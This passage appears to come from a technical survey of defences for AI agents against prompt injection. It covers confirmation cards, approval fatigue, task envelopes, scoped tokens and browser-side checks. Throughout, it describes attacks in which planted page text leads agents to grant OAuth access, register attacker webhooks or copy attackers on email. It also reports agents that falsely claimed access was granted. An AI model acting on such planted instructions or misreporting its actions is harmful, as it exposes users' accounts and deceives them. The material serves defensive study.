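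The researchers also tested 15 language models as approvers, since some products now use models for this. The models rejected 30% of attacks when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the trusted card. In one example, the agent secretly copied an attacker on an email to the user's boss. All 15 models approved the email when shown the agent's description and rejected it when shown the card. With the card, the models also rejected 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the researchers had used placeholder text instead of real messages. Without those cases, the figure would be about 2%.

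### Whether the approved action is the one that runs

An accurate confirmation prompt doesn't protect the user if the action changes after they approve it. Kodathala and colleagues examined software packages for building agents and were able to test eight approval mechanisms to see whether another party could change an action between approval and execution. Three prevented this, one prevented it unless the attacker could write to the stored session data, and four allowed it. In five cases, someone who restored an earlier state of the agent's run could also use one approval twice.

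The remedy for swapped or repeated actions is to store the exact action before asking the user to approve it, and to run only the stored copy. In one such system, the user's passkey signs a fingerprint of the complete action along with a single-use identifier. If the agent later submits different details, nothing runs. In its developers' tests, this stopped every attempt to swap or repeat an approved action. That result doesn't depend on how well a simulated user reads.

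Even the exact action a user approved can have a different effect later. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent. Suppose the buyer approves a message to her firm's mailing list, and an attacker adds an address to the list before the message goes out. The command has not changed, but the message reaches someone she did not approve. The paper proposes a dry run of risky actions so that the user can approve the effect. For an email, this would mean showing the actual recipients and checking them again when the message goes out.

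### Approval fatigue

All of these designs assume that somebody reads the prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. This figure alone does not prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless.

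Hyrax, a software blog, reports that people caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) in a test by Anthropic. The share they blocked fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with the classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. Weng cites an independent stress test in which the classifier missed a substantial share of risky actions, especially when the user's request was ambiguous.

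The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, compared with 3% of prompts. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous, but the difference suggests that they do engage with a single decision about something they care about.

Besides being inattentive, people misjudge what a task requires. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by answering 20 questions about which personal data it could share with tools such as a travel site. Participants could allow or refuse sharing, either always or just once. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data the task did not need, and every question warned participants that this might happen.

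At least once, 97.0% of participants shared more than the task needed. They shared unneeded data 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary, and 38% of the time even when they correctly thought it wasn't. They were more careful with sensitive data, sometimes too careful. They withheld their Social Security number in about 46% of the cases where the task needed it.

Wu and colleagues then trained a system to predict each person's choices, so that the assistant could ask less often. Its predictions were 85.1% accurate overall and 94.4% accurate when its confidence was high. The system could avoid many prompts about low-risk data, but it is not accurate enough for payments. It also learns from what people allow, and people allow too much, so even a perfectly accurate version would repeat their mistakes.

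Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested actions instead of data. In the study, 113 participants who did not work in software each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and referred the other ten to the participant. A third group first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never".

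| Group | Average number of prompts | Share of unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| Model screened the actions | 10.0 | 46% |
| Set their own rules | 10.9 | 67% |

The participants who set rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then usually approved the actions when prompted. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, so the prompts went to more permissive participants. But the participants who set rules also blocked fewer unrequested actions overall.

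These results complicate the argument for fewer prompts. The groups with 10 or 11 prompts were no more careful than the group with 18. All participants saw a plain description of each action, including any recipient or amount, and many still approved actions nobody had asked for. The approval rate among those who saw every prompt ranged from 21% for a public post about the user's travels to 88% for a call to the airport. Participants approved actions that looked helpful most often, and attackers often present planted instructions as help with the task. But the study took about 11 minutes, so it could not measure fatigue over weeks of use.

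Showing fewer prompts is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Each prompt should also make clear how the action differs from the request, for instance that the buyer asked for a summary and the assistant is about to send a message to an address she never mentioned. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) found some support for this using a review screen that shows what the pending action and earlier steps would together lead to. Reviewers who used the screen made fewer unsafe approvals and decided faster than those who read a complete log of the same evidence, although the sample was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals.

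Software must also limit how often an agent can ask for approval, or an attacker can repeat a request until the user gives in. None of the seven software packages in which Kodathala and colleagues could test this had a limit. Their own system allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. A simulated user who tires of prompts or overlooks details would be a fairly realistic test of such limits. With the limits in place, repeated requests still succeeded 45 to 60% of the time against the simulated user who overlooked details, down from 100% without them.

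An "allow similar" button reduces the number of prompts but can make a careless click more harmful. In the same simulations, it helped approvers who read most of the card, because the limits they had approved stopped later attacks. For approvers who often clicked without reading, it raised the success rate of one attack from 30% to 70%. Such permissions should expire quickly and never allow a new recipient.

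The buyer's assistant could reasonably ask her to confirm payments, messages to new recipients, forwarding rules, changes to passwords or recovery addresses, and access for outside applications. She might see a few of these prompts a day. The assistant should not need her approval each time it reads a page, drafts a reply or sorts mail.

### What timeouts and confirmations prevent

Confirmation is the most useful of these measures against in-place misuse, but only for a few actions. A confirmation card that trusted software builds from the real action could stop a forwarding rule or a shop order. As Irshad and colleagues acknowledge, it would not stop an assistant that reads the user's mail from leaking a detail by opening a web address. Timeouts help with in-place misuse only if they reduce the amount of untrusted text the assistant reads while signed in.

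Older measures such as timeouts and re-authentication work best against credential theft. An absolute timeout limits how long a stolen cookie works, while an idle timeout stops a thief only if they leave the session unused. A thief without the user's passkey cannot pass a step-up check that requires it.

A confirmation helps against forged input because it appears no matter who gave the command. However, its risk rating may be wrong. If an outsider enters a command as the buyer and includes his own address, the software in *The Verifiable Action Card* would find that address in the buyer's apparent request and rate the action as routine. The card would still show the address, but without the warning.

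A prompt to the user can keep an attacker from gaining a lasting foothold if it appears before the assistant creates a forwarding rule, schedules a task, grants a permission to another application or saves a memory from outside text. Logging out later would not remove that foothold.

Services with valuable accounts should therefore keep absolute timeouts, ask for a passkey before their most sensitive actions, and tie each of these approvals to the details of the action. Assistant vendors should build approval screens from the action itself. They should not rely on users to catch everything else, since people in these studies approved far too much even when the description was accurate.

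## Checking each action against what the user asked for

Confirmation relies on people noticing when an action differs from their request, and they often don't. Software could make the comparison instead if it had a task envelope, which is a record of the sensitive actions, with their exact parameters, that the user's task authorizes. If the buyer asks for a summary of a supplier's page, the envelope is empty. If she asks her assistant to pay the supplier $200, the envelope contains one payment of $200 to that supplier.

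Comparing an action with an envelope of permitted actions is easy, but producing the right envelope is much harder because people seldom state every detail of what they want.

### An agent that approved access nobody requested

In June 2026, Hossen also tested an envelope check against the two attacks described earlier, in which a planted note led agents to approve another application's access or register an outside address. The agents ran on Browser Use with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, both older than today's strongest public models.

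The note and the page where the agent acted were on different origins. In the consent scenario, the user asked for a summary, and the approval page named an application (Billing Export Helper), an account (Billing Workspace) and a requested permission with "privileged" in its label. In the webhook scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide, and the planted note supplied the webhook, an address to which a service sends notices of events.

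Besides the attacks and the harmless pages, Hossen ran two other kinds of test:

- In the authorized runs, the task itself named the application and account, or the webhook address, so the agent was right to act.
- In the near-miss runs, the task authorized the same application for a different account, Billing Workspace Archive, while the page still asked for Billing Workspace.

The authorized runs are important because a check that rejected everything would also stop every attack.

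Of the 73 attacks that succeeded without a defense, ten were on a page that asked the reader to review the request before approving it. Hossen then added a policy to Haiku's prompt stating that page text is untrusted and that only the user's task can authorize an approval. With this policy, seven of ten consent attacks still succeeded, and one of ten authorized runs now failed.

The same policy looked far better on another version of the pages, where only one of ten attacks succeeded. That version labeled the parties' roles in its addresses and code and used the words "OAuth consent", which may have helped the model connect the page with the policy. Real attackers don't label their text as untrusted, so tests on such pages can make a written policy look safer than it is.

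### One request through the check

Hossen's check works as follows in the consent scenario:

1. Before the agent starts, software derives the envelope from the user's words alone and gives it to the server.
2. The agent reads the page, follows the link and presses the approval button.
3. The server looks up the pending request to find which application wants access to which account.
4. The server completes the approval only if the envelope contains that application and account. It also checks that the submitted permission is the one it displayed.

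The same request, from Billing Export Helper for Billing Workspace, therefore has a different result depending on the task.

| User's task | Envelope | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the page | Empty | Rejected |
| Approve Billing Export Helper for Billing Workspace | That application and account | Completed |
| Approve Billing Export Helper for Billing Workspace Archive | That application and the archive account | Rejected |

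Planted text can change the request but not the envelope, because the software fixes the envelope before the agent loads any page.

With the check enabled, the server rejected the request in all 70 attack runs and completed the action in all 73 authorized runs. The 70 rejections were certain in advance because the envelope was empty and the agent had no other route to the action. It is more informative that the agents sent the request in all 70 attack runs, often more than once, for a total of 103 requests. The models were as easy to steer as before, so the check alone stopped the action.

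Without a check, whether an assistant submits the wrong action can depend heavily on the model. In the near-miss runs, Haiku submitted an approval for the wrong account five times out of five, and the server rejected each one. GPT-5.5 submitted none in eight runs and explained that the account on the page did not match the task.

The attacker could still influence the user after the service rejected the request. In 49 of the 53 consent attacks run with the check, the agent's final summary included an instruction to approve the access review as a next step. In two others, the agent falsely stated that access had been granted. A user who trusts her assistant might press the button herself or tell the assistant to go ahead, which could put the approval into the envelope of her next task. The service should tell her directly what it rejected, and the assistant should mark its summary as based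 on page content.

### What the experiment leaves open

Each attack group had only 5 to 10 runs, and each scenario used one planted note. The results show how consistently two models responded to particular pages, not how often attacks work in general. When the note on the labeled pages was less direct and in small print, Haiku approved the access in four of ten runs and the older GPT-5.4 in none.

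Hossen's server also never asked the user to re-authenticate, though a real service might require a passkey before granting access. The check did not compare the requested permission with the task, so an application could ask for more access than the user expected. Hossen acknowledges that a real envelope would have to name the permission too.

The largest gap is in how the system obtained the envelope. Hossen wrote it by hand in 40 of the 73 authorized runs. In the other 33, a program extracted it from the task but recognized only the two sentence forms used in the experiment and treated everything else as authorizing nothing. The experiment therefore shows that enforcement works once the envelope is correct.

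A service also needs to know when an agent is acting rather than the user, because a user acting directly should be able to change her mind without having to match an earlier request. It must also receive the envelope through a channel that planted text cannot reach. A company that runs agents on its own applications controls both the agents and the applications, so it could arrange this now. The buyer's mail provider and her assistant's vendor would first have to agree on a method.

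### Tasks that leave out the details

In Hossen's webhook task, the user authorized setup work but did not name an address, so the check would reject a legitimate address on the page as well as a hostile one. The user would then have to repeat the request with the address in it. Every address in the test's guides was the attacker's, so the experiment could not measure how much extra work this would create.

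*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "triage these tickets". This is a goal, and the model has to work out which operations it involves. OAuth scopes don't provide this detail, since permission to read files does not specify which files the task needs, who may receive their contents or when the task is over.

Some vague requests are missing only one detail. If the buyer says "pay the supplier's latest invoice", the amount and account number are in a document that an attacker could have forged. Her assistant's software could take the payee from her saved suppliers and ask her only about the amount, or about the payee if it is new. One question would not be enough for an open-ended request such as the one about the late delivery.

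The assistant can also propose limits on its actions for the user to review before it reads anything from outside. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) recommends turning plain-language limits into structured permissions that a person can inspect. The user then makes one decision about the whole task, which she may consider more carefully than a series of prompts. But if the task changes, the assistant must ask again, and by then it may have read an attacker's text.

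### Having a model match permissions to the task

Another approach is to have the server that issues OAuth tokens decide which permissions a task needs. *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from Cisco. A trusted program passes the user's original request to the server. When the agent asks for permissions, a language model on the server judges whether each one suits the user's request, and the token includes only those that pass.

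GPT-4o, acting as the judge, decided correctly 96% of the time for tasks that needed one tool, 86% for two tools and 72% for three. A task needs all of its permissions, so each additional tool adds another chance of failure. For three-tool tasks, the rate of wrongly withheld access reached 78%. Newer models would probably do much better, but a judge that is right 95% of the time about each necessary permission would still grant all three in about 86% of such tasks.

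The server also sometimes granted tools that the task did not need. In the test, these were random picks from the available tools, whereas an attacker would choose one that looked relevant. Even a perfect judge would limit only the kind of action. A token that permits transfers because the buyer asked for one would also permit a transfer to a different recipient.

Narrow tokens work when their scope is right. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) replays the same model-chosen action with a broad token and with a task-scoped one, and Hossen reports that the scope determines whether the action runs. The researchers supplied the permitted actions themselves, so this too is evidence about enforcing permissions, not about working out what a request permits.

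### Having each service work out the expected call

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, check the parameters as well, even when nobody knows their values at the start. Suppose a user asks her agent to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Their system handles this in five steps:

1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent cannot alter it, and both banks receive a copy.
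2. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program in a restricted language. This model sees no web pages or messages, so planted text cannot reach it.
3. Ordinary software extracts the part of the program that determines the transfer. The recipient must be the card account, the amount must be a quarter of the balance, and the balance must exceed $1,000.
4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 with a digital signature and a record of which question this answers.
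5. The agent requests the transfer and includes Citi's signed answer. Chase checks the signature, calculates $300 and completes the transfer only if the request matches.

If the agent requests $301 or names a different recipient, Chase asks the user. Ordinary OAuth would permit either transfer, because the agent has permission to make transfers. A user who confirmed every call would have to check the balance and the arithmetic herself.

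In tests based on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the system blocked all 634 calls that departed from the user's task. It allowed 71 of 100 legitimate tasks without asking the user for approval, and all 100 after the researchers rewrote the unclear ones. The translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and each service has to pay for its own.

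Asking the user about 29 tasks in 100 is tolerable if the questions are clear. The agent can reduce the number by proposing a more precise version of the task for the user to sign. But an agent steered by an attacker could put the attacker's address into that version, so the user would have to read it carefully. Text that the assistant composes is also difficult to handle, because the system treats a model's output as something no service can predict. An email containing a reply the assistant wrote would presumably need approval every time.

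Each service also sees the whole task, so the buyer's mail provider might learn which bills she is paying. Sharma and colleagues argue that a service must know the task to check whether the agent is following it. This holds for their design, but in Hossen's design a service needs only the part of the envelope that concerns it, which would reveal less.

### Tokens that anyone can narrow

A macaroon is a bearer token to which any holder can add restrictions but from which nobody can remove them. The design dates from 2014 and uses the HMAC function, which also appears in form tokens against CSRF. The service starts with a secret key k and computes a code for the token's identifier:

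s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

To add a restriction c₁, such as "read only", the holder computes

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

and passes on s₁ without s₀. The next holder can add c₂ in the same way but cannot work backward to s₀ to remove c₁. The service knows k, so it can repeat the calculation and check that the request meets every restriction.

The assistant's software could therefore copy a broad mail token, restrict the copy to one message for five minutes, and use only that copy for the task, without contacting the mail service for a new token. But the mail service must support such tokens, and each restriction has to be concrete. Sharma and colleagues note that a macaroon can cap a payment at $100 but cannot express "a quarter of my balance".

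Narrowing is especially useful when one agent gives part of a job to another. *Bounded Agents* (2026) defines a scope S by its permitted resources R, actions A and classes of data D, together with a set X of combinations of actions that it forbids. When an agent delegates, the two scopes combine as

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The second agent gets only the resources, actions and data that both scopes permit, and it inherits the prohibitions from both. For example, the buyer's assistant, which may read and send mail, might ask a read-only helper to summarize a message. The helper can still only read, and text planted in the message cannot widen its scope.

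*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a separate token for each action. In its example policy for a bank, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The protection does not come from the short lifetime. In one of the paper's scenarios, a system with only time and usage limits allowed eight calls before the limit stopped it. If the issuer gives the model a new token on every request, the agent still has ambient authority.

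The issuer must therefore check the request first. AgentCap requires important parameters, such as a payee, to appear in the user's request or another trusted source. An account number that comes only from a web page or a message fails the check.

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fewer ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 percentage points |
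| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

InjecAgent is another set of simulated attacks. The losses in the last column amount to between one and seven tasks, so they are rough estimates. Progent is an earlier system in which a model writes the policy for each task. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, it stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap but completed 68% of ordinary tasks, compared with AgentCap's 78%. Progent's policies often allowed only the values the model had predicted.

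Some of the remaining attacks aimed only to change the assistant's answer, which a check on actions can't prevent. Others used parameters the policy did not protect, or planted values in fields it had not marked as untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote each AgentDojo policy after reading the descriptions of its tools and user tasks, and did not test attackers who adapt to the policy. A vendor whose users make unexpected requests would probably write policies that leave more gaps or block more legitimate work.

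### Checking requests in the browser

These token systems need the cooperation of a service or a gateway in front of it. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead checks web requests in the user's browser. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser must send a request to the website, and the request usually shows what will happen. A rule about clicks would not work well, because the same click can delete a message on one page and open it on another. In an early experiment, an agent that could not open a certain site directly reached it through a search engine.

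The website publishes a list that matches its requests to actions, such as "view cart" or "place order", along with policies the user can choose from. A language model reads the user's task and selects the policies the task needs. If she asks for a coffee maker from Amazon for under $50, the model might select permission to view the cart and permission to place an order up to $50. After she confirms, a browser extension blocks everything else. It can also count orders, so the agent can't buy two items for $49 each.

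The models chose the right policies for more than 94% of tasks in each of three categories of website. They were less reliable at filling in details such as a spending limit. On the shopping tasks that needed such details, of which there were only 32, they got both the policies and the details right in 81 to 97% of cases. Some mistakes would stop the agent from finishing a task, and others would give it permissions it didn't need. If a request doesn't name a website, ceLLMate grants no access, so "buy a coffee maker" would fail.

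To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues wrote scripts that acted like a fully compromised agent on GitLab, a code host. The scripts tried to delete projects, register an attacker's key and do other damage while the policy allowed only work on issues. ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks and slowed page navigation by 7 to 15%. As in Hossen's test, the blocked actions were outside the policy by design. ceLLMate would not block an attack that posts a harmful comment, because the policy allows comments.

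The browser also can't always see the relevant details. A webhook registration contains the address, so the browser could compare it with the task. But an approval request may contain only a reference to something stored at the service, and Hossen notes that checking it requires the server's record. The published lists also take work to make and maintain. The researchers made one by hand for 51 GitLab functions, and a website would have to update its list whenever it changed the corresponding requests. The list adds no protection for actions missing from it.

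### Checks in agent frameworks

Many developers build assistants with ready-made frameworks that pass the model's function calls to the right program. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All of them let a developer choose which functions an agent can use, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are permitted. For example, if an agent can change the account that receives a shop's income, the framework will accept an attacker's account as long as it is in the right format.

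Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, checks every call before it runs and rejects any that fail. The function must be on the operator's list, restricted parameters such as account numbers must have approved values, and payments must stay below a ceiling. Some actions also need a single-use identifier to prevent repetition.

The system stopped all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it and 29 unauthorized calls from a model that was told why each call was rejected and tried again. It also allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main control test. The tests were small and run by the system's own developer, but they exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that passed the comparison with the ceiling.

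ScopeGate enforces the operator's standing rules but doesn't check actions against the user's task. Suppose an operator allows payments of up to $500 to approved suppliers, and the user asks to pay one of them $100. A steered agent could pay $499 without breaking the operator's rules. An assistant needs both general limits and permission for the specific task, a distinction Sharma and colleagues draw with nearly the same example.

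Mellafe Zuvic would reject any system that uses a model to set the limits, because an injection that corrupts the call could also corrupt the limits. That objection is right if the model has read the web page, but too strict if the model sees only the user's request, because the attacker can't influence it. That model can still make mistakes, though the attacker can't choose them, so an operator's fixed rules are a sensible backstop.

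All these checks also need to cover every route to the same result. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared 599 possible outcomes, such as deleting a file or reading a credential, under the permission settings of three coding agents. OpenCode's Plan setting stops the main agent from using the ordinary editing function, but the agent can still run commands that edit files. Plan allowed the same 537 outcomes as the less restricted Build setting. Gemini CLI's Plan setting also removes the ability to run commands, and it allowed only 76 outcomes.

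In Codex, the cautious settings made 597 outcomes possible and Full Access made 599. But under the cautious settings the agent could bring about only 53% of all outcomes alone, and the rest needed a reviewer. Under Full Access it could bring about 100% alone. A setting's name is therefore a poor guide to what it protects. For the buyer's mail, checking forwarding rules would achieve little if the agent could instead give an outside application access to the whole mailbox.

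### Standards for agent identity and delegation

For envelopes to work between companies, those companies need a shared way to identify an agent, the user it acts for and the task. OAuth already supplies some of this. According to *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026), existing OAuth extensions can limit a token to one service, represent one party acting for another, and carry structured details of a permission. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools, also uses OAuth. However, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao point out that MCP does not standardize checks on the purpose of each call or the source of its parameters.

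Several proposals at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, aim to link permissions to the user's task. These are individual drafts, which anyone can submit, and they expire after six months unless their authors renew them. *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (February 2026) would tie access tokens to specific tasks and declared purposes. Hossen also cites the Agent Authorization Envelope, a September 2026 draft of a format for permissions that software can evaluate.

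*Mission-Bound Authorization for OAuth 2.0* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes the most complete link between a task and its tokens. The assistant describes the goal, the accounts and the limits in a structured form. The login server works out the permissions, the user approves them, and the server stores a record of both. Every token for the task refers to that record. If the user cancels the task, the server stops issuing tokens for it, although existing ones may work until they expire.

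This could solve part of the clean-up problem, because the buyer could cancel one task without disconnecting her mail from the assistant. But the draft lets each server decide how to turn a task into permissions, and it does not check individual actions. McGuinness considers it enough on its own only for low-risk work. The draft was current in early December 2026 and expires on January 7, 2027, unless its author renews it.

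The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN project has a specification for requesting and approving access, but according to McGuinness it does not tie the approval to the tokens that follow. NIST has a rule against treating a token as a sign that the user is present. Following it keeps a service from treating an agent as its user, but does not show the service what the user asked the agent to do.

Vendors therefore have standard ways to carry narrow permissions but no agreed way to derive them from a request. They can already build a system that does both within one company, but between companies they would have to rely on private agreements or on drafts that may change.

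### How envelope checks fare against the four failures

An envelope check is the best protection available against in-place misuse when the action has clear parameters and the user has named them. It stops an unwanted payment or access grant even if the model follows the planted text completely, without the user having to notice anything. It works less well for vague tasks, and it doesn't control the content of a permitted message. It doesn't stop data from leaking through a web address unless it also covers ordinary page requests.

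An outsider who enters a command as the buyer can defeat the check, because the software then derives the envelope from the outsider's task. Sharma and colleagues' signed tasks would help if the buyer had to approve the task's text in a window that other websites and extensions cannot control.

A stolen token does less damage if it works only for one task and a short time. The checks on browser sessions offer little protection against a stolen cookie. A thief would use the cookie in their own browser, where ceLLMate isn't running, and a service that applies envelopes only to agents might treat the thief's requests as the user's.

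The check also works well against attacks that persist at connected services. Forwarding rules, webhooks and access grants each have a recipient that software can compare with the task, so it can reject them before they are created. False memories can corrupt the envelope unless the software derives it without using the assistant's memory. If the buyer asks to pay "the usual account" and the software looks up that account in memory, an attacker who has planted a false entry there can choose where the money goes.
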